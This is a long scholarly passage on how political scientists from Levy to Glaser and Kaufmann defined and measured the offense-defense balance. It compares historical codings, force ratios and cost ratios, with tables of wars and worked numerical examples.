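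For 1789–1815 the authorities agreed on offense, but their reasons again had little to do with new weapons. Revolutionary France raised far larger armies than its predecessors. Napoleon divided his forces into corps that marched separately, fed themselves largely from the country they crossed, and came together for battle. If a coder counted only technology, as the title of Levy's article suggests, this period would look much like the decades before it, and the years of agreed offense would fall from 55 to 30.

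Fearon offers a way to decide whether such a success is evidence about the offense-defense balance. A state that finds a better way to fight before its rivals do may win more often both when it attacks and when it defends, which changes the balance of power between them. Prussian drill would have helped Frederick hold a position as well as storm one. To count his victories as evidence of offense dominance, a coder would need to show that his methods helped him more in attack than in defense.

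Napoleon's period passes this test more easily. His enemies raised large armies of their own, and invasions then succeeded in both directions. French troops entered Vienna, Berlin and Moscow, and the allies entered Paris in 1814. An advantage that only France had would not explain the allies' success. The offensive code for 1789–1815 is therefore plausible, but the advantage came more from how states organized and used armies than from their weapons, so writers who credit offensive technology have the wrong cause.

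### Whether the historians judged independently

Levy admitted several limits to his survey. He relied mainly on works in English, so he may have missed disagreements among French, German or Russian historians. He also covered only war on land, and a scholar coding war at sea might divide the same centuries differently.

A more serious problem is that historians read one another, so when ten authors agree, nine of them may have repeated the first. Parker describes how this happened with the "military revolution," the historian Michael Roberts's name for a transformation of European warfare between 1560 and 1660. Roberts introduced the idea in a 1955 lecture. George Clark adopted it in a book three years later, and then almost every work on early modern Europe that mentioned war summarized it. A survey of such works would find wide agreement that came largely from one lecture.

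One of Parker's own errors also spread this way. In 1972 he called the new fortresses the *trace italienne*, believing that people in the sixteenth century had used the term. Other historians, including Rogers, adopted it. In 2014 the Belgian scholar Philippe Bragard reported that he could find no early modern example, and when Parker searched for his source, he could not find one either. The mistake concerned only a name, but a mistaken verdict about the fortresses' effects could have spread just as easily.

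Levy did not calculate a formal reliability statistic, which would correct for agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders each call half of all periods offensive and half defensive. If they chose at random, they would agree half the time. If they actually agree on 80 percent of the periods, the usual correction subtracts the 50 percent expected by chance and divides the remaining 30 points by the 50 points of possible agreement beyond chance. The result is 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

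That calculation requires every coder to judge the same list of periods. The scholars Levy cites wrote about different centuries, divided periods at different dates and often gave no explicit code. His 265 years therefore measure how much of the past lacked a settled verdict in the literature he read. They don't measure how often two trained coders would disagree when using the same definition and evidence.

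### Definitions that cannot replace one another

Levy complained more that authors treated different definitions of offense dominance as equivalent. Some meant that attackers could conquer territory. Others meant that weapons had certain properties, that an attacker needed few resources, or that striking first brought an advantage. These conditions can occur separately. For example, a state might gain a large advantage by destroying its enemy's aircraft on the first morning of a war but still be unable to conquer any land.

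The choice of definition also determines which prediction a finding can test. A finding that arms races were intense in an era of strong first-strike incentives neither confirms nor refutes a claim about the relative cost of attack and defense.

Some combinations of definition and prediction turn a theory into a tautology, a statement that is true by definition. If a scholar codes eras by Wright's audit and then predicts that aggressors will succeed in the offensive ones, the prediction only repeats the definition. Levy noted that a scholar could still use the audit to predict how often wars occur, because that is separate from whether aggressors win them. Similarly, if offensive superiority is defined by the incentive to strike first, the familiar claim that it gives states a reason to strike first is true by definition.

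Nuclear weapons created a further problem, because missiles can destroy a country's cities without an enemy first defeating its forces, as was normally necessary before 1945. Offense has an overwhelming advantage if the balance means how well states can protect their populations, but defense has the advantage if it means how easily a state can conquer a nuclear-armed rival, because the victim can retaliate. Jervis had taken the second view and treated the threat of retaliation as equivalent to a strong defense.

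The usual prediction that offensive advantage makes war more likely also fails for nuclear weapons. The power to destroy cities can make both sides more cautious, so an enormous offensive capability may favor peace, while the power to destroy an opponent's missiles before launch can make war more likely. Fearon similarly argues that deployment matters, because nuclear forces that can survive an attack favor defense, while bombers crowded onto exposed airfields invite attack. A scholar who applied an older coding of offense to the years after 1945 would miss these differences. Levy concluded that the concept of the offense-defense balance, as scholars then used it, was too vague and broad to be useful in theoretical analysis.

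### The attack/defense force ratio

Levy preferred to define the offense/defense balance by the attack/defense force ratio, which is the number of attacking troops needed to overcome an enemy in prepared positions, divided by the number of defending troops. A higher ratio means a stronger defense. If the ratio is three to one, an attacker needs 60,000 troops to defeat 20,000. If new guns reduce it to two to one, 40,000 are enough.

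This avoids the tautology in Wright's audit because it separates the difficulty of attacking from the outcome. An attacker with 100,000 troops would win in both of these cases, so the audit would record two identical successes, but the force ratio would show that attacking had become easier. The ratio also gives a coder something to count, whereas most of Levy's authorities had offered general impressions of castles, guns and campaigns. They were not measuring the ratio he preferred, so their disagreement does not show that scholars would disagree about it.

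The ratio is hard to estimate, however. Battle records show how many troops each side brought, which may differ from how many it needed. An attacker who wins at five to one might also have won at three to one. Commanders often do not attack when they expect to fail, so the hardest cases leave no battle to examine.

Troop quality also distorts the figures. At Crécy the French attacked with about three times as many men and lost, which implies they needed a ratio above three to one. At Leuthen Frederick attacked with about half as many men as his enemy and won. Much of the difference must come from the commanders, the ground and the training of the troops, so comparing these two battles alone would greatly exaggerate any shift toward offense between 1346 and 1757. A coder would need many battles between comparable armies before assigning a value to a period.

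Even a reliable figure for one pair of opponents might not describe an era. Fearon warns that if the required ratio varies greatly from one pair to another, scholars cannot easily estimate a balance for the whole international system. In fifteenth-century siege warfare, for example, Rogers points out that large central governments could afford artillery while most small states and rebellious nobles could not. The new guns helped the king of France take a vassal's castle more than they helped the vassal take one of the king's.

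Troop numbers also leave out the cost of equipment. By 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on arrows, lances, bows and other traditional supplies. Two besieging armies of equal size could therefore differ greatly in cost. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later proposed a ratio of costs, which would include spending on guns as well as troops.

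## 1991 to 1998: opposite rankings of the same centuries

Levy's force ratio is hard to estimate even for one pair of opponents, and the political scientists who tested offense-defense theory over long periods in the 1990s used other measures. Hopf found that the balance hardly changed between 1495 and 1559, and in 1991 he used this finding to challenge Kenneth Waltz's argument that a system with two leading powers is more stable than one with several.

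Hopf's first period, 1495–1521, falls entirely within the era that Levy's authorities agreed was offensive, and almost all of his second, 1521–1559, falls within the era they disagreed about. Historians who stressed artillery would support Hopf's finding that little changed between the two periods, while those who stressed the new fortresses would not.

Hopf's case is a weak test of offense-defense theory because neither the amount of war nor the offense-defense balance, as he measured it, varied much. As Fearon notes, the case can at most be consistent with the theory. Showing that a change in the balance changes the amount of war requires a longer period in which both vary.

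### Codes built from weapons and alliances

Van Evera covered the two centuries after 1789 and coded diplomatic and military conditions separately. For diplomacy, he asked whether defensive alliances formed and worked, and how many strong states were ready to join the weaker side against an expanding power (balancing).

In the table of his estimates below, "aggressors" and "defenders" mark the side a factor favored, and "medium" means the factor fell in between or helped both sides.

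| Period | Military: actual / believed | Diplomatic: actual / believed | Combined: actual / believed | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders / defenders | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors / aggressors | Medium / aggressors | Aggressors / aggressors | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders / defenders | Defenders / defenders | Defenders / defenders | Low |
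| 1856–71 | Medium / medium | Aggressors / aggressors | Aggressors / aggressors | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders / medium | Defenders / defenders | Defenders / defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders / aggressors | Aggressors / aggressors | Defenders / aggressors | High |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors / mixed | Aggressors / aggressors | Aggressors / aggressors | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders / medium | Defenders / defenders | Defenders / defenders | Low |

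In Van Evera's account, diplomacy explains much of the change in the offense-defense balance during the nineteenth century. After 1815, conservative governments gave up mass armies, and Britain was willing to act against any state that tried to dominate the continent. After the Crimean War of 1853–56, Britain turned inward, and Russia, resentful of the harsh peace, lost interest in preserving order to its west. France and Sardinia took Lombardy from Austria in 1859. Prussia and Austria took Schleswig-Holstein from Denmark in 1864, and Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. The other powers stayed neutral each time. After 1871, Bismarck built a network of defensive alliances, and in 1875 Britain and Russia together warned Germany against attacking France again.

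The codes fit the theory well. The level of war was low in all three periods when leaders thought defenders had the advantage. It was high in three of the four periods when they thought aggressors had it, and medium in the fourth. Using the actual balance instead makes 1890–1918 a clear exception. Van Evera thought other data would have to be very different to reverse the result.

But a reader cannot work out the combined codes from the separate ones. For the period before 1792, Van Evera codes the military factor as favoring defenders, diplomacy as medium, and the combination as medium. For 1890–1918, he again codes the military factor as favoring defenders, but diplomacy as favoring aggressors. That should move the combined code toward aggressors, yet he codes the period as favoring defenders. He could answer that machine guns, barbed wire and railways helped defenders far more than eighteenth-century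 fortresses had, but a three-grade scale doesn't record the size of an advantage. He also knew how much war each period had seen when he weighed the factors, so he could have weighed them to fit the theory without noticing.

The length of the periods also affects the rankings. Van Evera codes the military balance of 1919–45 as favoring aggressors, although he says defenders had the advantage until the late 1930s.

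Van Evera ran two further tests, on ancient China and the United States, and considered both weaker than the European one. China had two hundred independent states in the 700s BCE, seven by the end of the 400s and one by the end of the 200s. He treats this decline as a clear measure of the growing power of offense, and finds that war became more frequent and more brutal as that power grew. However, the number of surviving states depends on how often rulers go to war as well as on how easily they win, so it is not independent evidence about the balance. He also cites China's larger armies and better siege engines, but he judged the balance there partly by the results of wars, which he did not do systematically for Europe.

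### Codes built from the wars themselves

Fearon thought that nobody could code a whole era as offense- or defense-dominant by examining its weapons and doctrines. He began by defining the offense-defense balance for a single state as the difference between what it can expect to gain by attacking and what it can expect if it has to defend against an attack. Anything that raises the value of attacking relative to defending favors offense.

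This definition distinguishes an offensive advantage from superior power. Suppose new artillery raises a state's chance of winning from 40 to 70 percent when it attacks, and from 60 to 90 percent when it defends. The state is now much stronger, but its chance of winning is still 20 percentage points lower when it attacks than when it defends, so the offense-defense balance has not changed. Fearon used the distinction against Jonathan Shimshoni, who had argued that technology cannot determine the balance because creative commanders can almost always engineer an offensive advantage, by which he meant a high chance of winning. Fearon replied that creative commanders can also engineer defensive advantages, and that the balance depends on how the two compare.

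Judging the offense-defense balance for a whole era is much harder than judging it for one state. Several inventions usually arrive together, and a coder has to weigh them against each other, as with the mobility and firepower of nineteenth-century armies. The same invention can also affect two states differently. Fearon's example is a weapon that kills more civilians and destroys more property near the battlefield. It may make attack more attractive to an autocracy, because the damage then falls on another country, but make defense more attractive to a democracy if its people fight harder when their own towns suffer.

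Classifying weapons as offensive or defensive is also difficult, and the experts in Geneva failed to do it in 1932. Fearon notes that even for tank warfare, Mearsheimer doubted the usual assumption that greater mobility helps the attacker.

Fearon's solution was to judge the balance by the wars fought in a region over, for example, fifty years. If they were mostly long contests of attrition, with few decisive battles and small, hard-won changes in territory, defense was dominant. If wars between roughly equal opponents were short, with decisive battles and large changes in territory, offense was dominant. A new period begins when a war surprises observers so much that they revise their view of attack and defense. Fearon chose the French Revolutionary Wars and the First World War as dividing points, which left 1648–1789 and 1815–1913 to compare.

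Fearon's method resembles Wright's historical audit, but Wright asked whether states that wanted change got it by fighting, while Fearon asked how quickly and completely either side won. In a footnote to his 1984 dissertation, Van Evera had endorsed a similar measure, the share of the warring states' territory likely to change hands, but he did not use it.

Fearon took his figures from Levy's list of wars involving great powers.

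| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars with a great power on at least one side | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Median length of these wars | 4 years | Under 10 months |
| Average great-power battle deaths in these wars | 152,000 | 39,000 |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length of these wars | 6 years | About 5 months |
| Median great-power battle deaths in these wars | 50,500 | 107,000 |

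Wars involving at least one great power became only slightly less frequent, but wars between great powers became much rarer. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 14 wars between great powers from 1815 to 1913 instead of four.

By Fearon's measure, the earlier period was more defense-dominant because its wars dragged on. Historians' accounts of its sieges support him. So does Frederick the Great's remark that even great successes would win a prince only a small frontier town, or land not worth the losses. Frederick's own conquest of Silesia was an exception.

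Levy's authorities give less support for the later period, since most of them coded the years after 1850 as defensive. Fearon grants that the most sophisticated technical arguments favor defense in the second half of the century. But the wars Europeans fought were unusually short, and decisive battles usually settled them.

Leaving out the First World War has little effect on his finding about the frequency of wars. Including it would make five great-power wars in 104 years, still about a third of the earlier rate. His claim that the earlier wars were bloodier depends more on the omission. The five great-power wars of the twentieth century killed an average of 4.3 million people each in battle, so including the First World War would change the comparison.

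### Whether alliances belong in the balance

Suppose Britain makes it known that it will help France if Prussia attacks, and Prussia if France attacks. Attacking becomes less promising for both, and defending becomes easier. Fearon acknowledges that this would favor defense by his definition, but he still wanted to restrict the offense-defense balance to things that states cannot easily choose, such as geography and available technology.

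He worried mainly that the theory would become true by definition. States may balance and form defensive alliances because they are satisfied with what they have. Satisfied states seldom start wars, so a coder who counts their diplomacy as "defense dominance" will find that defense dominance goes with peace, even if the ease of conquest had no effect on whether states fought. Counting diplomacy also removes much of the theory's appeal, which was that it explained war by outside conditions. Scholars had long believed that balancing keeps the peace, and they would still need to know why states balance at some times and not others.

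Fearon also pointed out that diplomacy may be a reaction to weapons. If a new weapon makes attack easier, frightened states may quickly form alliances, which may prevent war. A scholar who looks only at weapons would then classify the peaceful period as offense-dominant, while one who counts alliances could classify it as defense-dominant.

Van Evera agreed that states cooperate more closely against aggressors when offense is strong, but thought that the other effects of a strong offense outweigh this cooperation. His broader definition also suited his purpose, which was to measure how feasible conquest was. A ruler planning a conquest has to defeat everyone who comes to the victim's aid. Bismarck's opportunity in 1866 came largely from the neutrality of Britain, France and Russia, and Austria would have estimated its danger poorly if it had used a measure that ignored those powers.

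Soon after Van Evera published his definition, Davis, Finel and colleagues criticized it in *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory*, a set of letters to the journal that had printed his article. According to Lynn-Jones's summary, the critics argued that the definition has too many variables to measure and makes the prediction that easy conquest leads to war a tautology. Glaser and Kaufmann, whose proposal appeared in the same issue as Van Evera's article, left alliances out of their cost ratio.

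The dispute is partly about purpose. A victim's allies matter for predicting whether a particular aggressor will succeed, but they have to be kept separate when measuring what a technology contributed, or a change in British foreign policy will look like a change in the power of guns. Van Evera's table gives military and diplomatic codes in separate columns, so readers can separate the two, though he used the combined code for his main conclusion.

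### The nineteenth century

Van Evera and Fearon disagree most sharply about the years between Napoleon and the First World War. Alliances only partly explain their disagreement about the decades right after 1815. Van Evera codes the military balance of 1816–56 as favoring defenders because mass armies had disappeared. Fearon answers that nothing had been invented to restore the power of defense. Leaders still knew how to raise a mass army, and a state that raised one while everyone else kept a small army would have had a great advantage in attack.

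Van Evera judged the forces that states actually had, while Fearon judged the forces they could have had. Both approaches are defensible. Small armies make conquest harder while they stay small, but classifying the period as defense-dominant hides the possibility that governments kept them small because they feared mass armies.

The two also divided the century differently. All four of Fearon's great-power wars began between 1853 and 1870: the Crimean War, the war of 1859 in Italy, and Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870. The last three fall in 1856–71, the only part of the century that Van Evera codes as favoring aggressors. That is about 0.19 great-power wars a year, a higher rate than in 1648–1789. The Crimean War was the only one in the rest of 1815–1913, a total of more than eighty years.

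Fearon averages over the whole century and cannot isolate this burst of war, because his method needs intervals long enough to contain a reasonable number of wars. He can test whether offense dominance explains the difference between two long eras, while Van Evera can also test whether it explains changes in how often wars occurred within one. A slow change in politics could make a theory fail the first test even if it passes the second.

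Even so, the second test doesn't isolate the effect of weapons. Van Evera thought that some military changes in 1856–71 favored offense and others defense, and that the collapse of balancing by other powers gave Prussia the opportunity to expand. His evidence for these years better supports the claim that neglect by other powers encourages aggression than the claim that offensive technology does.

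The years from 1890 to 1913 create a problem for both scholars. Van Evera considers the years before 1914 the high point of belief in offense, and his table records a high amount of war for 1890–1918. But Europe's great powers fought each other only in the last five years of that period. Fearon asks why, if belief in an easy offense is such a powerful cause of war, it took 24 years to produce one. Van Evera can reply that the belief made the July 1914 crisis much harder to control once it began. Fearon's problem is that he counts the two Balkan Wars of 1912–13 among the short, decisive wars of the period, which makes offense look strong just before the stalemate of the First World War.

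### How the finding reverses

Changing the coding rules one at a time shows how the same history can support opposite conclusions. Under Van Evera's combined codes, the eighteenth century is coded as medium and the nineteenth as mostly favoring defenders. War among great powers became rarer between the two centuries, as offense-defense theory predicts.

If a coder leaves out diplomacy but keeps Van Evera's military codes, both centuries favor defenders, except for 1856–71, which is rated medium. The balance then barely differs between them, so it cannot explain why great powers fought so much less in the second. The theory still partly succeeds, because 1792–1815 and 1919–45 still combine an offensive advantage with a lot of war.

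If the coder then replaces the military codes with Fearon's evidence from the length and decisiveness of wars, the nineteenth century ranks as more offense-dominant than the eighteenth. The nineteenth century was also more peaceful, so offense dominance is now associated with less war.

Van Evera and Fearon even draw opposite lessons from Germany, whose borders were the hardest to defend among the major powers. Van Evera finds that Prussia and then Germany started the most major wars: those of 1864, 1866, 1914 and 1939, and that of 1870 jointly with France. Fearon counts the wars each state fought after 1815 and finds that France fought 22 and Britain and Russia 19 each, while Germany fought fewer than half as many. Many of the wars that France, Britain and Russia fought were colonial and carried no risk of an enemy army reaching their capitals. Exposed borders may make a state more likely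 to start a large war near home but less likely to fight small ones far away.

Fearon also found some support for the usual theory that war is more likely when offense has the advantage. Of the 67 wars between states since 1815 in the data he used, 59 were between neighbors or states less than 150 miles apart by water. This fits the theory because distance favors defenders, although neighbors also have more to quarrel about. He counted the peace among major powers since 1945 as further support, because nuclear weapons make conquest extremely dangerous.

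To explain the nineteenth century, he argued that a stronger offense usually raises the variance of war, making total victory or total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. He called the settlements that two states would both prefer to war the bargaining range. The narrower this range, the more likely negotiations are to fail.

In his example, two equally strong states divide a region, and each values a share *x* of the territory at √*x*. A state that holds very little therefore cares more about gaining or losing a given amount than one that holds nearly everything. The example leaves out the costs of fighting.

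| Possible outcomes of war, all equally likely | Value of war to each state | Smallest share each would accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| Everything or nothing | (√1 + √0) / 2 = 0.50 | 25%, because √0.25 = 0.50 |
| Everything, half or nothing | (√1 + √0.5 + √0) / 3 ≈ 0.57 | 32%, because √0.32 ≈ 0.57 |

When war can end only with one state taking everything, both states prefer any division between 25–75 and 75–25 to fighting. When a stalemate is also possible, the range shrinks to divisions between 32–68 and 68–32, because war is safer and each state demands more to stay at peace.

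The fate of governments fits this argument. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no monarch of a major power lost the throne because of a war. For 1815–1975, Fearon cites a study by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Randolph Siverson and Gary Woller, who found that 18.8 percent of governments that fought a war were violently replaced during it or within three years. The figure was 29.5 percent for those that lost, and 44 percent for those that lost a war they had started.

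But politics had changed as well as armies. Fearon also argues that after the Revolution, rulers increasingly had to justify their wars to the nation, so a defeat could bring them down at home even if no enemy reached the capital. He also mentions the historian Paul Schroeder's view that the peace settlement of 1815 resolved many of the disputes behind earlier wars. Either change could have reduced war even if the offense-defense balance had stayed the same.

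### What short wars can measure

Fearon concedes that his measure can change when the balance, as he defines it, does not. Suppose that attackers and defenders each win 20 percent of wars, and the other 60 percent end in stalemate. Better roads and supply then raise each side's chance of winning to 45 percent and reduce stalemates to 10 percent. Attackers have gained nothing relative to defenders, but wars are now short and decisive, so a researcher using Fearon's measure would record a shift toward offense.

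He considered the measure good enough to test the usual theory, because many scholars would call such a change offensive anyway. But given that concession, he may have found that great powers fight less when wars are decisive, rather than when attacking is easier than defending.

Fearon excludes diplomacy from his definition, but it also affects how long wars last. Van Evera notes that Bismarck ended the war of 1866 quickly partly because he feared that France or Russia would intervene. A coder who takes the war's short length as evidence of offensive strength is therefore counting possible intervention in favor of offense, when it should favor defense.

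Unequal strength is another difficulty. In 14 of the 18 wars between 1815 and 1913, only one side included a great power, and a strong state may beat a weak one quickly whatever the offense-defense balance. Wars between great powers are a fairer comparison, but there were only four, and one of them, the Crimean War, was long and centered on a siege.

The wars that leaders choose to fight may also differ from the ones they avoid. Fearon cites figures showing that major powers that started wars won slightly more than half of them before 1800 and 73.6 percent in the nineteenth century. He takes this as a sign that leaders had become more cautious and attacked only when they were likely to win. If so, they probably avoided wars that would have been long and evenly matched. The wars they did fight would then look short and decisive even if attacking a well-prepared equal had become no easier.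 To rule this out, a coder would have to estimate how hard it would have been to attack in the years when nobody did.

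## 1998: Glaser and Kaufmann propose a cost ratio

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), the American political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann based their definition of the balance on an estimate of what an attack would require, whether or not anyone launches it. They were answering critics who complained that offense-defense theory had no agreed definition of the balance and that nobody could measure it.

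Glaser and Kaufmann defined the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take a defender's territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If a state has spent $10 billion on its army and an invader would need forces costing $25 billion to defeat it, the balance is 2.5. A higher number favors defense, and a number below 1 means that an attacker can win while spending less than the defender.

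Jervis had similarly asked how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends. The cost ratio corrects a weakness in Levy's force ratio, which counts only troops. Suppose 20,000 soldiers hold a fortress, and an attacker needs 60,000 soldiers and a train of siege guns to take it. Each soldier costs 1,000 crowns, the fortress cost 40 million and the guns cost 30 million. Levy's ratio is 3. But the attacker spends 90 million crowns and the defender 60 million, so the cost ratio is only 1.5.

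### Resources and skill

Predicting who would win requires knowing the two states' relative resources as well as the cost ratio, because some states can afford to spend far more than others. An attack should succeed if the attacker's resources, divided by the defender's, exceed the cost ratio. If the cost ratio is 2.5, an attacker with twice the defender's resources should fail, and one with four times the defender's resources should succeed. This assumes that both states devote the same share of their resources to the war and use their forces equally well.

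A defensive advantage does not make every state safe. Machine guns and trenches favored defenders in 1914, but Germany still overran most of Belgium, whose army was a small fraction of the size of Germany's. Lynn-Jones describes the offense-defense balance as the ease with which a state can turn its power (its resources) into a threat to others. When defense is strong, a state needs a great deal of power to threaten a neighbor, but some states have enough.

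Glaser and Kaufmann treat military skill as a separate cause of victory. An army may win because it is larger, because attack is cheap, or because its commanders are better. Any of these can produce a quick victory, so Glaser and Kaufmann do not infer the balance from how wars turned out.

### Six choices behind one number

An analyst has to settle six matters before the ratio has a definite value. The first is the cost of fighting. Y is the price of the attacker's forces and excludes casualties, but the attacker's tolerance for casualties affects how large those forces need to be. A general who will accept 200,000 casualties may attempt an attack with 400,000 soldiers that a more cautious general would attempt only with 600,000. An analyst comparing two periods therefore has to assume the same tolerance for losses in both. Otherwise, a change in rulers' tolerance would look like a change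 in weapons.

The ratio also depends on how much territory the attacker wants. In October 1973, Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal and held a strip of the far bank, within range of their own air-defense missiles. When they advanced beyond that cover on October 14, they lost about 250 tanks in a day. The cost ratio would be much higher for an attack meant to take the whole Sinai peninsula than for one meant to take the strip, even with the same two armies on the same ground in the same month.

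Glaser and Kaufmann measure the outcome of wars, not battles. Napoleon defeated the Russians at Borodino in 1812 and entered Moscow a week later, but lost most of his army on the campaign. Y here is the cost of an army that could have stayed in Russia and forced its government to give in, which was far more than the cost of winning at Borodino.

Their fourth rule, the optimality assumption, requires the analyst to suppose that both sides use the available technology as well as possible. This keeps skill out of the ratio. It also fits the theory's purpose of explaining what states do by the conditions they face rather than by their generals' blunders.

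The rule is harder to apply when the best method is an invention. Napoleon's practice of marching in separate corps needed no new weapon, so Austria could in principle have adopted it decades earlier. If "available" covers every method anyone could have thought of, the corps system did not change the balance, and part of the agreed offensive advantage of 1789–1815 disappears. If it covers only methods that armies already knew, the analyst has to decide when each method became known, and to whom.

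Glaser and Kaufmann's fifth choice is to calculate a balance for a dyad, or pair of states, instead of a whole international system, because much of what determines the cost of an attack differs from one pair to the next. A French army could march into the southern Netherlands but needed a fleet to reach England.

Even one pair of states, A and B, has two balances, because A's attack on B may cost more or less than B's attack on A. Glaser and Kaufmann call these directional balances. Multiplying them gives a compound balance for the pair.

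| Cost ratio when A attacks B | Cost ratio when B attacks A | Compound balance | Neither can conquer the other if A's resources are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 | 1/2 × 6 = 3 | between 1/6 and 1/2 of B's |
| 3 | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | between 1/3 of B's and 3 times B's |

The product measures how wide a range of resources leaves both states secure. In the first pair, A can conquer B once it has more than half of B's resources, and B can conquer A once it has more than six times A's. Both are therefore safe only when A has between 1/6 and 1/2 of B's resources, a range whose upper limit is three times its lower one. In the second pair the upper limit is nine times the lower one, so the balance of resources can vary much more before either state is in danger. The security dilemma is at its worst when the product falls below 1, because no division of resources then protects both states, and each can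 become safe only by making the other unsafe.

However, the compound balance does not show which state is vulnerable. If A and B in the first pair are equally rich, A can conquer B with resources to spare, even though the compound balance of 3 suggests a moderate advantage for defense. The compound balance may help a scholar explain an arms race between them, but B's generals would need the two directional figures.

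### What goes into the ratio

Glaser and Kaufmann include five factors.

| Factor | Usual effect on the cost of attack |
|---|---|
| Technology | Mobility tends to lower it; firepower tends to raise it |
| Geography | Distance, mountains, rivers and seas raise it |
| Force size | Larger forces on both sides raise it, because the defender can cover the whole front |
| Nationalism | Raises it when people fight harder for their own country and resist occupation |
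| Resources captured during the war | Lower it when an invader can use what it seizes |

Glaser and Kaufmann judge a technology by whether it helps advancing forces as much as it helps stationary ones. Barbed wire favors defense because it helps troops who stay where they are and hinders troops who move. Portable bridges favor offense because they help troops advance. Lynn-Jones, who credits the example to Quester, counts bridging equipment as almost unambiguously offensive because armies need it mainly to cross rivers inside enemy territory.

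This test improves on the older lists of offensive and defensive properties because it distinguishes a tank's armor from a bunker's. It also supports Wright over Fuller in their dispute about range, if both sides have the same weapons.

The test is more reliable for judging combat than for judging a war. An army on the offensive advances in a few places and holds still along most of its front. Weapons that strengthen the stationary sectors free troops for the advance, as the Spanish delegation had pointed out about fortresses in 1932. A defender also has to move when it counterattacks. The test alone does not reveal either effect, so an analyst has to work through the whole campaign to find them.

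Force size is the factor most likely to lead coders to opposite results. Van Evera counted technologies that allow larger armies as favoring offense. Glaser and Kaufmann reason that 100,000 soldiers along a 500-kilometer border provide only 200 per kilometer, which leaves gaps an attacker can find, while a million provide 2,000 per kilometer and may close those gaps. Both accounts can be right at different scales. Napoleon's armies were large enough to overwhelm fortresses but far too small to fill a frontier, while the armies of 1914 soon filled a continuous line from Switzerland to the sea. A coder who applied either rule to both periods would therefore get one period wrong.

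Authors also mean different things by captured resources. Lynn-Jones distinguishes between resources that a conqueror can exploit, resources that help pay for the conquest itself, and resources that help pay for the next one. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio includes only resources that help with the present war. If an invasion would cost $30 billion and the army can seize $6 billion worth of food and fuel on the way, the attacker has to supply only $24 billion. Against a $10 billion defense, the ratio falls from 3 to 2.4. Coal mines that will enrich the conqueror ten years later make the war more tempting but do not change the ratio.

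Glaser and Kaufmann exclude alliances for much the same reason Fearon does. The theory is supposed to explain how states choose allies, so counting alliances would include an effect of the balance in the measure of it. They also exclude first-move advantages, which concern when to use existing forces, not what a state must buy to be able to conquer.

### Net assessment as a measuring instrument

Defense analysts already do most of the analysis that the ratio requires. In a net assessment, they compare two sides' forces to judge whether one could carry out a given mission against the other. Mearsheimer, a critic of offense-defense theory, had used this approach to study whether one state could defeat another by blitzkrieg, a rapid armored breakthrough. Lynn-Jones notes that Glaser and Kaufmann's method differs mainly in its starting point. They take the defender's forces as given and work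 out what attacking force would beat them.

An analyst first chooses a level of defending forces and calculates its cost. The analyst then tests an attacking force in a combat model, a set of equations that estimates losses and movement from the size and quality of the units and the terrain. If the attack fails, the analyst enlarges the attacking force and reruns the model until an attack succeeds. Suppose the defender's forces cost $50 billion. If attacking forces costing $50 billion, $75 billion and $100 billion fail but one costing $125 billion succeeds, the balance is between 2 and 2.5. Lynn-Jones's proposed exercise at Fort Irwin follows the same steps with real troops, but uses one piece of ground to represent the whole world.

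Glaser and Kaufmann illustrate the method with Posen's (1984) study of the front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, *Measuring the European Conventional Balance*. Posen wanted to find out which improvements to NATO's non-nuclear forces were worth the money, and he began by assessing the forces on both sides in Central Europe. His analysis implied that a Pact attack with a force advantage of 1.2 to 1 would probably fail. Glaser and Kaufmann conclude that the offense-defense balance there was higher than 1.2.

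This result is only a lower limit. The true figure could have been 1.3 or 5, and Posen had no reason to find out which, because he was interested in the forces the two alliances actually had. It is also a ratio of forces, and to convert it to costs, an analyst would need prices for Soviet tanks and divisions, which the Soviet government did not buy on an open market.

The optimality assumption complicates the result further. If NATO had deployed its forces badly, a better deployment for the same money would have been even harder to defeat, so the balance would still be above 1.2. But if the model had the Pact attacking badly, a better attack might have succeeded at 1.2 to 1, and the limit would no longer hold. An actual force posture is therefore safe to use for this purpose only if the modeled attack is close to optimal.

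Other analysts were more pessimistic about the same front. In *An Unfavorable Situation*, a RAND research note, Thomson (1988) complained that people too often said they thought the balance was better than others believed. He considered such remarks to have no analytical content. Glaser and Kaufmann's procedure at least requires an optimist and a pessimist to state what attacking force they think would be sufficient, and under what assumptions.

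### How exact the estimate has to be

Glaser and Kaufmann argue that rough estimates are often enough, and that for many purposes a scholar only needs to know whether the balance was higher in one case than in another. Suppose an attacker has 1.5 times the defender's resources, and analysts place the balance somewhere between 2 and 4. Their estimates differ by a factor of two, but the attack should fail even if the lowest is right. To test whether an invention made war more likely, a scholar may only need to know whether it raised or lowered the balance.

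But a rough estimate can't predict the outcome when the possible values lie on both sides of the attacker's resource advantage. If the analysts' range had been 1 to 2, the same attacker might have won or lost. Great powers are often within a factor of two of each other in strength, so for them a fairly small error can reverse the prediction. The claim that rough estimates suffice holds best when the two sides are very unequal or when defense is far stronger than offense.

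Even a relative estimate requires rough magnitudes when inventions with opposite effects arrive together, because a scholar who knows only the direction of each effect cannot work out their net effect.

### Whether the errors of 1914 were avoidable

Glaser and Kaufmann's main historical case is the First World War. They argue that a competent analysis of the evidence available before the war would have shown the leaders of 1914 that defense was strong and that their belief in attack was wrong. If nobody can measure the balance, those leaders could not have known this, and their belief was an unlucky guess.

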